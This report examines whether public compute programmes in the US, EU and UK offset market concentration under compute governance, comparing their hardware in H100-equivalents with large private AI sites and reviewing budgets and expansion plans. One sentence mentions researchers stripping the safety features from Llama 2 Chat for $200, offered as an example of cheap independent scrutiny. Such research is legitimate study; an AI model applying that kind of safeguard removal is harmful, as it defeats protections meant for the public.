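# Can public compute programmes offset the concentrating effects of compute governance?

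## Why compute governance might concentrate AI, and what public compute is meant to do about it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute governance is the regulation of AI through chips, the data centres that house them and the amount of calculation that goes into a model. A public compute programme is a government scheme that gives researchers, public bodies or firms time on AI hardware free or below cost. A few companies already own most of the hardware, and some critics expect rules about compute to strengthen those companies further. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom each have a public compute programme, and one hope is that these programmes will counter this concentration.

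### Units

A training run is the computation that produces one finished model. Its size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, that it performs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

A cluster is a set of chips linked so that they can work on one task together. Its measure is a speed, FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18 operations a second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so the run achieves only a share of the cluster's peak speed, which engineers call utilisation. Multiplication connects the two quantities:

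training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Clusters contain different kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, adds up a site's peak speed and divides by 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the peak speed of one H100 with 8-bit numbers. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents therefore has a peak of about 20 exaFLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, it would finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days and one of 10^26 in about 195. An H100 is only half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so comparing one machine's 8-bit speed with another's 16-bit speed introduces a factor-of-two error. Epoch AI warns in the notes to its cluster database that the H100-equivalent "isn't a well defined measurement" and works fairly well only for machines built since about 2021.

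Building a frontier cluster typically costs around ten times as much as the training run done on it, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The owner keeps the cluster and can use it for the next run, for experiments or for serving customers, while someone who borrows time on it gets only the run. A small cluster can in principle complete a large run if it has long enough. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the speed of the leading clusters doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, so by the time a model has trained for a year, the market will have changed from the one its makers planned for.

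A startup that has trained a good model also needs chips to run it for customers. Sastry and colleagues report that most AI compute goes to this stage, called inference, rather than to training.

### The instruments

Sastry and colleagues explain why governments find compute attractive to regulate. Large clusters are easy to detect, suppliers can deny chips to particular buyers, and regulators can count operations. The supply chain also runs through very few firms. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these properties, since anyone with a copy can share it.

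Compute governance has five main instruments. A compute threshold places extra duties on a model or its developer once training exceeds a set number of FLOP; *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the examples of 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Export controls bar or restrict the sale of chips to certain countries, as US rules have done for advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. Customer checks require cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, to identify who is renting large amounts of it. Reporting rules require developers and cluster owners to tell the government about large training runs and large clusters. Licensing would require developers to get permission before using compute above some level, and it has drawn the strongest objections on competition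 grounds.

### How the rules could favour incumbents

The simplest mechanism is the fixed cost of compliance. Suppose that the tests, filings and lawyers for one model cost $2 million. That is 2% of the cost of a $100 million training run but 0.2% of a $1 billion one, so the relative burden is ten times greater for the smaller developer. Compute thresholds are meant to prevent this by exempting small developers. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that without them, regulation would punish startups and entrench the biggest firms.

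The defence holds as long as the threshold stays well above the compute small developers use. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) finds that any fixed threshold covers more models each year, and that the yearly increase grows, because training runs keep getting larger. A rule written for the three or four largest developers could eventually cover firms well behind them. How far this happens depends on whether regulators raise the threshold. The same paper notes that the EU's AI Office and the US Bureau of Industry and Security both have the authority to adjust the scope of their rules.

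Compute governance could also concentrate AI by making chips scarce. The more drastic ideas that Sastry and colleagues examine include a yearly cap on AI chip production and a government reserve that would buy most of the best chips and release them at a chosen pace. They expect either policy to raise the price of compute, and they expect a cap to hurt most those who already struggle to pay. Export controls, which are already in force, leave laboratories in restricted countries short of chips, while American buyers face, if anything, fewer rivals for the same chips.

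Compute governance can also concentrate AI through privileged access, where the rules let approved firms do what others must ask permission for. In November 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended its controls to Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely through data centres in third countries. BIS (2026) presented this as closing a way around the existing restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for qualifying buyers and users headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting by the exporter. An American cloud company that qualifies can equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence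 that a Malaysian competitor's supplier needs. Small American firms may benefit too, since the exclusion depends on nationality rather than size, but few small firms build data centres abroad.

A political worry underlies all of these. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* takes up an argument by its analyst Adam Thierer that large AI companies often write the regulation that binds them. If so, the rules are likely to be ones that large companies can comply with and small ones cannot. Sastry and colleagues accept that regulatory capture is a real danger of compute governance, and add a second danger, that the state would gain control over a vital resource. They recommend confining controls to industrial-scale computing.

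### What the price of hardware does by itself

The size of these effects is disputed, mostly through argument rather than measurement. Sastry and colleagues, for instance, treat concentration as a risk to guard against but do not estimate its size. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, warns that doing nothing is also risky, because delay would let large technology firms extend their existing market power.

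It is fairly clear that much of the concentration would exist without any regulation. Pilz and colleagues compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, though they think the overall distribution is broadly representative. The cost of the leading machine's hardware had been doubling roughly every year and reached about $7 billion by March 2025. Epoch AI now estimates the capital cost of an AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of power that its computers draw, including $26 billion for servers and networking.

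Renting is cheaper than building but still far beyond most budgets. Sastry and colleagues wrote that the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost at least $100 million from a cloud provider. Their own assumptions (H100s at 990 trillion FLOP/s, 30% utilisation, $5.60 per chip-hour) put the cost much higher, at about $520 million, and give about $105 million for a run the size of GPT-4.

The timing also supports this. When Sastry and colleagues published in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached the American order's 10^26 threshold, but most AI compute was already in private hands. Three cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominated the rental market outside China, and most major developers of large models were their subsidiaries or partners. The order's reporting duty cannot have caused that concentration. Regulation may add to it, but hardware costs had already narrowed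 the market.

Free public compute helps a researcher in the same way whether rules or prices had put good chips out of reach. It does much less to reduce compliance costs, which depend on how the law treats users of public machines.

### Subsidised access as redistribution

Sastry and colleagues (nineteen co-authors, five of them then at OpenAI) treat public compute as part of compute governance, though it is sometimes described as a remedy for it. They describe three ways a government can use compute to govern AI: seeing who is doing what, enforcing rules, and changing who gets compute. Subsidised access belongs to the third, which they call allocation. They observe that the AI industry, and a few organisations within it, hold a disproportionate amount of compute relative to academia, startups and community projects, and they say one goal of schemes like the American one is to narrow that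 gap.

They argue for redistributing compute partly because professors leave for industry, full-time or part-time, to get access to it. That may leave fewer people to train new researchers, less research on goods that no company can sell, and less checking of what companies say about their own systems. Governments can also give compute to particular kinds of work, such as defences against cyberattack, and so speed up protective technology relative to dangerous technology.

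They caution that compute is useless to people who lack the skill to use it, and that subsidised projects need oversight because public and academic users can also do risky work. They also note that many economists would rather give money than goods, because they think recipients know best what they lack; a laboratory short of engineers gains little from more chips. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that compute is convenient to regulate because it is easy to meter and deny, but this also makes it easy for owners to keep it to themselves, so sharing becomes the exception.

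The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is one of the three main examples of public compute programmes. It began in 2024 as a pilot under the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and it pools computing, data and models from federal agencies and private donors for researchers and educators. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre that is to turn the pilot into a permanent service.

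The EU set up its AI Factories in 2024 by amending the law behind EuroHPC, the joint body that buys and runs Europe's public supercomputers. Each factory combines an AI supercomputer with technical support for startups, small firms and researchers.

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of publicly funded supercomputers for AI. Sastry and colleagues cite both AIRR and NAIRR as programmes explicitly intended to correct the imbalance between industry and everyone else.

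### Three tests of "offset"

Offsetting concentration means undoing some of it, but people can use the word in quite different ways, so it helps to separate three tests.

- Competition at the frontier: can a university, startup or public body use the programme to train a model at or near the highest current capability?
- Competition below the frontier: can startups and small firms use it to build models and products that they could not otherwise afford, and hold their own against larger companies in some market?
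- Independent research and scrutiny: can people with no stake in the leading developers study AI on their own terms and check those developers' claims?

The third is the least commercial, but there is a serious case that it matters most. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* argues that the organisations that control compute also decide what gets built and evaluated, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) treats unequal access to compute as a threat to scientific freedom.

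A programme can pass one test and fail another because the tests involve very different amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, a model Meta had released for anyone to download, using $200 and a single chip. The finding was of public interest, and it cost less than a millionth of the price of a training run of 10^26 operations. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, at least two hundred times less than GPT-4.

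How a programme divides its machine's time matters as much as the machine's size. Over a year at 30% utilisation, the cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents delivers about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. A single project using all of it would have exceeded the old American threshold. Split evenly among 900 projects, it gives each about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is enough to train another AlphaFold 2 but only about a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The same hardware could serve the first test or the third, but time given to one group is unavailable to the other.

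Eligibility rules alone can decide the second test, however many chips are available, because a scheme open only to academics does nothing directly for startups. NSF's listed goals for NAIRR are faster innovation, a larger AI workforce, more capacity and better use of existing resources, and advances in "AI interpretability, security and trust". NSF also says that the next phase will create pathways for startups and small businesses. Anyone who faults NAIRR for failing the first test is holding it to a goal that NSF does not list, namely training a rival to the leading commercial models.

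Conversely, a government that gave one national company exclusive use of its public supercomputer might gain another frontier developer but no independent scrutiny, and so meet only one of the tests. To scrutinise a closed commercial model, researchers need both compute and the developer's permission to query or inspect the model.

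## How much hardware the programmes have, and how much the largest private sites have

The largest machine in the three programmes is JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany with about 24,000 H100-equivalents. The largest private AI site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1,475,000, roughly sixty times as many. Analysts estimated the Colossus 2 figure largely from satellite images and permits. The JUPITER figure does not come directly from its specification sheet, because operators of public machines tend to advertise speeds two to four times higher than a training run could use.

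Hardware counts show the most a programme could do if it gave all its hardware to one project. They can therefore rule out some hopes for public compute, but they are a poor guide to what an ordinary user receives.

### Turning chips into H100-equivalents

Epoch AI bases its unit on 8-bit speed because, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most frontier training runs now seem to use 8-bit numbers.

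Based on the manufacturers' data sheets, a GH200, which joins an H100-class chip to an ordinary processor, counts as 1 H100-equivalent. An A100, from the generation before the H100, counts as about 0.32, and a chip from the newer Blackwell generation as about 2.5. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) is consistent with the Blackwell figure. It lists Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that OpenAI uses, as gaining 100,800 Blackwell chips, or 255,000 H100-equivalents, on 1 November 2026.

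Converting to H100-equivalents is less reliable for chips not made by Nvidia. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, has 11,912 AMD MI250X chips. An H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but an MI250X runs no faster. LUMI is therefore equivalent to about 4,600 H100s at 16 bits but only 2,300 at 8 bits.

Operators of public machines usually advertise "AI exaflops" instead, but these figures vary widely with how many bits are used for each number. Horizon, a new machine at the University of Texas at Austin's Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), has 4,000 Blackwell chips. TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026) lists its AI speed as 20 exaFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 40 with 8-bit and 80 with 4-bit. Yarbrough's *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (2026) reports that the chips' peak is 0.14 exaFLOP/s with the 64-bit numbers that scientific simulations often need, which is about 1/570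 of the 4-bit speed.

Horizon has about 10,000 H100-equivalents, counting each of its 4,000 chips as 2.5. Dividing 80 exaFLOP/s by the speed of an H100 would overstate the total as 40,000, and using the 8-bit figure would still give 20,000.

The remaining factor of two almost certainly comes from sparsity. Nvidia's chips can skip part of the work when two of every four numbers in a block are zero, which doubles their speed, and the company's data sheets normally quote the doubled figure. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs do not use sparsity, so it halves the data-sheet figure. TACC does not mention sparsity beside its numbers, but they work out to 10^16 8-bit operations per second for each chip, twice what a Blackwell chip can do without sparsity. The 21 exaFLOP/s often quoted for Isambard-AI, the largest British machine, includes the same doubling.

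When a total is large, uncertainty about its number format and sparsity can change the estimate by hundreds of thousands of chips. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Floods Europe With 35 Supercomputers Spanning 23 Countries*, put the combined speed of the new machines at up to 800 exaFLOP/s. That is about 100,000 H100-equivalents if the figure is 4-bit with sparsity, like Horizon's 80 exaFLOP/s, and 400,000 if it is 8-bit without sparsity.

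Chip names are a smaller source of confusion. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two Blackwell chips, so an order for 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 or 100,000 chips. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean 50,000 chips.

World rankings cannot replace a conversion. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by a test with 64-bit numbers. Horizon came 24th in November 2026, and JUPITER was in the top ten, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). But entry is voluntary, and AI companies mostly do not enter their largest clusters, so a top-ten machine can still be a small fraction of the size of Colossus 2.

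### The American machines

The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood describes the NAIRR pilot as a portal to donated resources. NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own, so the pilot's size changes as machines join and retire.

In 2024 CSET calculated that the first set of federal contributions totalled 3.77 exaFLOP/s, which it equated to roughly 5,000 H100s. It counted six resources available as of April that year: four general-purpose supercomputers (Summit, Frontera, Delta and Lonestar6) and two groups of specialised AI machines. CSET added up the published speeds of their processors, converting them to 16-bit speeds without sparsity where possible.

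The figure of 5,000 is a little high by Epoch AI's measure. It implies about 754 trillion operations per second per chip, which matches a slower version of the H100 that fits into an ordinary server slot. Epoch AI's unit is a version that does about 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers, and dividing the total by that gives 3,800.

Excluding Summit is a much larger correction, because this machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory supplied 87.5% of the total and was due to close in October 2024. Without it, 0.47 exaFLOP/s remained, equivalent to about 620 H100s by CSET's conversion or 480 by Epoch AI's. Even that overstates the capacity suited to training AI. Over a third of it came from Frontera, which had more than 17,000 ordinary processors and only 360 graphics chips, and CSET notes that companies rarely use ordinary processors to train AI.

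CSET's analysts then revised their post to include the time that NAIRR had granted. Projects held about 3.3 million hours on chips or groups of chips. The analysts left out 750,000 of these hours because they had not yet been assigned to a particular machine. The rest came to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which the full set of machines could perform in about ten days at peak speed. The headline speed therefore described hardware that NAIRR's users could reach, but most of the time on it went to other users.

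The list has since changed almost completely, and Summit is no longer on it. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) gives chip counts for the federally supported machines as of January 2026. The largest contributions are 608 Grace Hopper (GH200) chips in Vista, at TACC, and 456 H100-class chips in DeltaAI, at the University of Illinois. Three smaller additions in San Diego, Pittsburgh and Indiana bring the H100-class total to 1,360. The machines also have about 900 A100s and some 1,200 older or weaker chips. The total is about 1,800 H100-equivalents, excluding a handful of experimental AI processors that would not change it much.

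That total may be slightly low. Johnson's *Investing in the Future of Research* describes an expansion of Delta and DeltaAI for NAIRR with 208 Grace Hopper chips and 64 H200s. If the January list does not include these chips, the total is closer to 2,100.

Measured by 16-bit speed, NAIRR's federal machines now have about half the capacity of the original set. Most of that drop disappears at 8-bit precision, because the new chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which Summit's could not do. The newer machines are also much better suited to AI, but the pilot has gained far less raw capacity than its list of new systems suggests.

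NAIRR also gets only part of these machines. Johnson reports that Delta and DeltaAI provide 2.6 million A100-equivalent hours a year for NAIRR projects. That equals about 300 A100s running all year, or a little under 100 H100-equivalents. The two systems together have between 640 and 910 H100-equivalents, depending on whether the January list includes the expansion, so NAIRR's share is between a tenth and a seventh. *Allocation Information by Resource*, a guide from NCSA, the Illinois centre that runs both machines, confirms that only part of Delta goes to NAIRR and that most of DeltaAI goes through ACCESS, the NSF's general scheme for granting supercomputer time.

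Horizon has 10,000 H100-equivalents, five times the total on NAIRR's January list. It opened to early users on 17 November 2026 but is not yet in full production. TACC grants time on it through its own calls and has advertised large early allocations for science teams that need a machine of this class, so it makes sense to count Horizon as American public compute but separately from NAIRR.

Another machine, Nexus, opened at Georgia Tech in October 2026 and will contribute to NAIRR. The NSF invested $20 million in it (Georgia Tech, 2026). As a rough guide to scale, Stargate Abilene's estimated cost of $31.2 billion works out at about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, and at that rate $20 million would buy about 650 H100-equivalents.

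The Energy Department's laboratories have bigger systems. One of these systems, Lux, entered the TOP500 at number 14 in November 2026 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). Dahan and colleagues list the department's main computing centres as alternatives to NAIRR. American companies also give the NAIRR pilot cloud credits and access to their models, which cannot be counted in chips.

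### The European machines

Four machines make up most of the EU's public AI capacity. According to the operators' specifications, JUPITER has about 24,000 GH200 chips, Leonardo in Italy has 13,824 A100s, MareNostrum 5 in Spain has 4,480 H100s and LUMI has 11,912 AMD chips. These are equivalent to about 24,000, 4,400, 4,500 and 2,300 H100s respectively, or about 35,000 in total. JUPITER accounts for two thirds of the total. Leonardo has more than half as many chips as JUPITER but less than a fifth of its capacity, because its chips are a generation older.

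The AI Factories are a newer addition to this network, and most of their own hardware has yet to arrive. By March 2026 the EU had selected 19 factories, with plans for 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade, according to *High-Performance Computing* (2026), a presentation on the EuroHPC programme. It gives an expected size of about 25,000 AI processors for each of the largest factories, roughly as many as JUPITER has now. The contract for LUMI's successor dates from August 2026, and the machine should start in 2027, Rißka reports in *LUMI AI Factory*. IT4Innovations' *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe’s Most Powerful Supercomputers* (2026) puts the new machine's AI performance at about ten times LUMI's.

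At least four of the countries that host an AI Factory have new machines running. Germany has JUPITER, and Bulgaria has an upgrade called Discoverer+. EuroHPC inaugurated Arrhenius in Sweden in September 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026) and DAEDALUS in Greece a month later. However, EuroHPC ordered JUPITER, Arrhenius and DAEDALUS as general scientific supercomputers, and the AI Factories were attached to them later. The Swedish and Greek machines are mid-sized, and together with EuroHPC's older and smaller systems they probably add a few thousand H100-equivalents, which would bring the European total to somewhere under 40,000.

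Until the new machines arrive, an AI Factory is often a support service attached to an existing supercomputer. It can still help startups, for example with moving their code to the machine, but it does not add chips.

### The British machines

Britain's AI Research Resource has one large machine and one small one. The large one, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 GH200 chips, or about 5,400 H100-equivalents. It is larger than Leonardo or MareNostrum 5 and a little over half the size of Horizon.

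Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, started with 1,024 Intel chips, or about 860 H100-equivalents by their rated 8-bit speed. In January 2026 the government announced a £36 million upgrade to make the Cambridge centre six times more powerful by that spring, which would mean about 5,200 H100-equivalents. But servers and networking for Stargate Abilene cost about $21,000 per H100-equivalent on Epoch AI's figures, and at that rate £36 million would buy only around 2,300. The sixfold increase may well refer to some other measure of speed. Either way, the AIRR has between 6,000 and 11,000 H100-equivalents, most of them in Bristol.

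### How Epoch AI measures private sites

Companies seldom disclose how many chips a site contains, so Epoch AI's analysts estimate the number from outside evidence. They find sites through news reports, company announcements and construction visible in satellite images. They then buy detailed images and look for permits.

Cooling equipment is the most useful thing in the pictures. AI data centres give off so much heat that most of them have rows of large fans on the roof or around the walls. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, the analysts worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its number of fans. Nearly all of the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity gives the power that the computers can draw, and the power gives the number of chips:

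power for computing = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power for computing ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

The overhead in the second formula is about 1.74 for recent Nvidia servers, so each watt for an AI chip comes with another 0.74 watts for processors, memory and networking. Suppose the analysts estimate from the fans that a site has 100 megawatts, and each chip is rated at 1,200 watts. Each chip then accounts for about 2,090 watts, and the site can power about 48,000 of them. If they are Blackwell chips, that is 120,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts often have to infer the type of chip too, by assuming that the owner installed whatever it had been buying about three months earlier.

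The analysts' estimates can be checked against permits and company statements. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. For Stargate Abilene, they had six sources for the power of each building, with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147.

The method can go wrong. When the analysts misidentified the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, their model gave a power estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. On 6 November 2026 they cut their estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu, in China, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 after revising which chips it contained. Epoch AI expects a given power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The error in H100-equivalents could be larger where the analysts have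 to guess which chips a site contains.

An error of that size matters when ranking private sites against each other, but much less when comparing them with public machines, where the gap is a factor of sixty or more.

### The comparison

The top five sites on Epoch AI's list are SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, Oracle's Stargate Abilene (used by OpenAI), Amazon's New Carlisle (used by Anthropic), Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta. The last two are almost level. New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but has less computing capacity, presumably because Amazon's own Trainium chips do less computation per watt than Nvidia's latest chips.

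The table's last column shows how many times larger Colossus 2 is than each machine or site. H100-equivalents are calculated from 8-bit speed without sparsity. The oldest NAIRR chips have no fast 8-bit mode, so they are compared with the H100 on 16-bit speed instead.

| Machine or site | Main chips | H100-equivalents | Date of figure | Colossus 2 is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | | | | |
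| NAIRR, all listed federal machines | 1,360 H100-class, about 900 A100 | about 1,800 | January 2026 | 820 times |
| Horizon (US, early users only) | 4,000 Blackwell | about 10,000 | November 2026 | 150 times |
| JUPITER (Germany) | about 24,000 GH200 | about 24,000 | as installed, 2025 | 61 times |
| MareNostrum 5 (Spain) | 4,480 H100 | about 4,500 | as installed, 2023 | 330 times |
| Leonardo (Italy) | 13,824 A100 | about 4,400 | as installed, 2022 | 340 times |
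| LUMI (Finland) | 11,912 MI250X | about 2,300 | as installed, 2022 | 640 times |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 GH200 | about 5,400 | as installed, 2025 | 270 times |
| Dawn (UK, before its upgrade) | 1,024 Intel Max | about 860 | as installed, 2023 | 1,700 times |
| **Private** | | | | |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | not stated | 1,475,000 | November 2026 | – |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 302,400 B300 and others | 1,019,000 | 1 November 2026 | 1.4 times |
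| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Trainium | 818,000 | 19 October 2026 | 1.8 times |
| Prometheus (Meta) | not stated | 770,000 | November 2026 | 1.9 times |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | not stated | 769,000 | November 2026 | 1.9 times |

The public machines in the table total about 53,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over 60,000 with generous guesses for Nexus, the newest European machines and the Cambridge upgrade. Colossus 2 is 24 to 28 times as large as all of these public machines together, and the five private sites combined are about 80 to 90 times as large. At equal utilisation, Colossus 2 could do in six days what JUPITER does in a year, and in eleven hours what all of NAIRR's listed federal machines do in a year.

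The public machines are also small compared with more ordinary private sites. On 1 November 2026 Epoch AI recorded a newly operational site at Ulanqab, in northern China, with 48,000 H100-equivalents. That site is far from the top of the list, but it is twice the size of JUPITER. On the same day, Stargate Abilene added 255,000 H100-equivalents, at least four times the whole public total.

The leading companies also have computing capacity outside these five sites. Epoch AI estimates that the 99 data centres on its list hold about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Most large developers use several sites, so whole programmes would compare less favourably with whole companies than with single sites.

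These numbers are close to decisive for the first test of offset, competition at the frontier. No public machine now running could match a training run that used a large part of one of the biggest private sites for months. The numbers do not settle the other two tests, because a laboratory that needs 64 chips to examine how a model works does not need a million, and Isambard-AI is very large for that purpose.

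### Shared machines, scattered machines and customers

The figures above show what each machine could do if it ran only AI work, but most public machines also run other work. CSET found that many of NAIRR's first resources were already close to full and also served other research. Dan Stanzione, TACC's director, calls Horizon a balanced system for AI and simulation, and the university's examples of its work include tracing flash floods and testing the power grid against winter storms. Georgia Tech's main example for Nexus is a simulation of blood flow. Such projects may be better uses of public money than another language model, but they leave less chip time for AI. If half of JUPITER's time went to simulation, the half left for AI would equal about 12,000 H100-equivalents.

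Adding public machines together is also misleading, because a developer could not train one model across all of them. In ordinary training, the chips must exchange updates to the model after each small step before starting the next. For a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), one set of updates is about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A group of four chips in Horizon has two network links of 800 gigabits per second each, and could send that in one second. A line of 100 gigabits per second between two computing centres would take 16 seconds. Over 100,000 steps, the transfers between centres would take more than 18 days.

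Some groups have trained models across distant sites using methods that exchange updates much less often. But the EuroHPC presentation describes the EU's plan for its AI Factories as a "federated network" for sharing resources and giving secure access across borders. A user in Lisbon may be able to run a job in Jülich, but the machines will not operate as a single machine. The table's largest public number for a single training run is therefore JUPITER's 24,000, and the 53,000 is useful only for judging how much work many separate projects could do.

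The figures for private sites are also uncertain, because Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other as one data centre, whether or not their owner has linked them in a single network. Its figure for Colossus 2 may therefore overstate the size of the largest cluster there.

Private sites also serve customers, and their owners often rent space to other companies on secret terms. Epoch AI says it sometimes does not know who uses a site or how much of it they use. The average data centre on its list draws 60 to 80% of its maximum power because of idle time and maintenance.

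To combine these doubts in the public side's favour, suppose that Epoch AI has overestimated Colossus 2 by a factor of 1.4 and that its owner gives only a tenth of the site's actual capacity to one training run. That run would still have about 105,000 H100-equivalents, ten times as many as Horizon and nineteen times as many as Isambard-AI. JUPITER would come within a factor of five of that number, but only if Jülich gave the whole machine to a single run for its full duration.

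## Budgets and expansion plans: is the gap closing?

JUPITER has 24,000 H100-equivalents, which was about 8% of the capacity of the largest private AI site in mid-2025 and 1.6% in November 2026. Over the same period, the figure for Isambard-AI fell from 1.8% to 0.4%. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site in June 2025, New Carlisle, had 300,000 H100-equivalents, and that Colossus 2, the largest now, has almost five times as many.

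All three governments plan to expand their compute programmes. The European and British plans would give researchers several times more compute than they have now, but they probably won't close the gap with the largest private sites. Private sites are growing faster, and much of the public money either depends on future budgets or pays for something other than chips. It therefore matters whether a government has spent the money, committed it or only hopes to provide it.

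### The United States

In January 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years, or about $430 million a year. At Stargate Abilene's estimated cost of $31,000 per H100-equivalent, the whole sum would pay for a site with about 84,000 H100-equivalents and leave nothing for staff or electricity. NSF instead began the much smaller pilot in 2024.

In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre, according to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). That is $7 million a year, less than 2% of the task force's annual figure. The San Diego Supercomputer Center and TACC will use the money to run a national portal, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply the computing. This may help first-time users more than extra chips would, but it adds no computing capacity.

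NSF's new programme of state and regional AI hubs has a budget of about $100 million, and none of that buys compute either. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) requires each hub, a consortium led by universities or other non-profit institutions, to find its own money for chips, storage, software and cloud services. NSF pays for technical staff, training and coordination, typically $4–12 million per hub over five years. Proposals for the first ten or so hubs were due on 4 November 2026.

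In NSF's announcement of the hubs, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that regional partners could together pay for compute on a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone. The task force had evidently expected more of a federal programme. The hubs may still attract large sums from states, companies and charities, since a consortium has to show that it has the machines or is acquiring them. But this favours states that can already raise the money, and NSF describes access to AI infrastructure as highly uneven across the country.

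The Energy Department has much bigger plans, now part of the Genesis Mission, a White House programme for using AI in science. In October 2025 the department announced two Nvidia systems for Argonne National Laboratory. Equinox, due in the first half of 2026, is to have 10,000 Blackwell chips, and Solstice 100,000. Solstice would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, ten times as many as JUPITER and about a sixth as many as Colossus 2. The department also announced two AMD systems for Oak Ridge. Lux is already running, and Discovery should arrive in 2028.

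Companies in these partnerships provide some of the capital and share the machines, so the chip counts overstate what public researchers will get. The department's scientific priorities are also likely to come first. Solstice could narrow the gap in hardware without doing much for a university group that wants to study language models.

### The European Union

The EU's largest plan is for AI gigafactories, which would be bigger than its AI Factories and mostly privately financed. EuroHPC JU opened a call for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment* (2026) reports total funding of up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. The sites come in two sizes, and EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets out the terms.

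| Terms for each site | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents at full scale | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, first phase (firm) | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, second phase (conditional) | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| National money | at least equal to the EU's | at least equal to the EU's |
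| Minimum power for computing at full scale | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |

Only the first-phase money is firm, with €1 billion coming from the EU and at least as much again from national governments. A further €4 billion from the EU depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC JU. The European think tank Open Future pointed this out on the day of the launch in *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), noting that member states had yet to agree on that budget.

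None of this money pays directly for construction. Governments will buy computing time for five years after a site opens, and the consortium that owns the site must finance building and running it. Open Future's later article, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), calls the arrangement "guaranteed demand". It reduces the risk for investors, who know the site will have at least one large customer. It also means governments will pay nothing for gigafactory time until the first site opens, probably in the second half of 2028.

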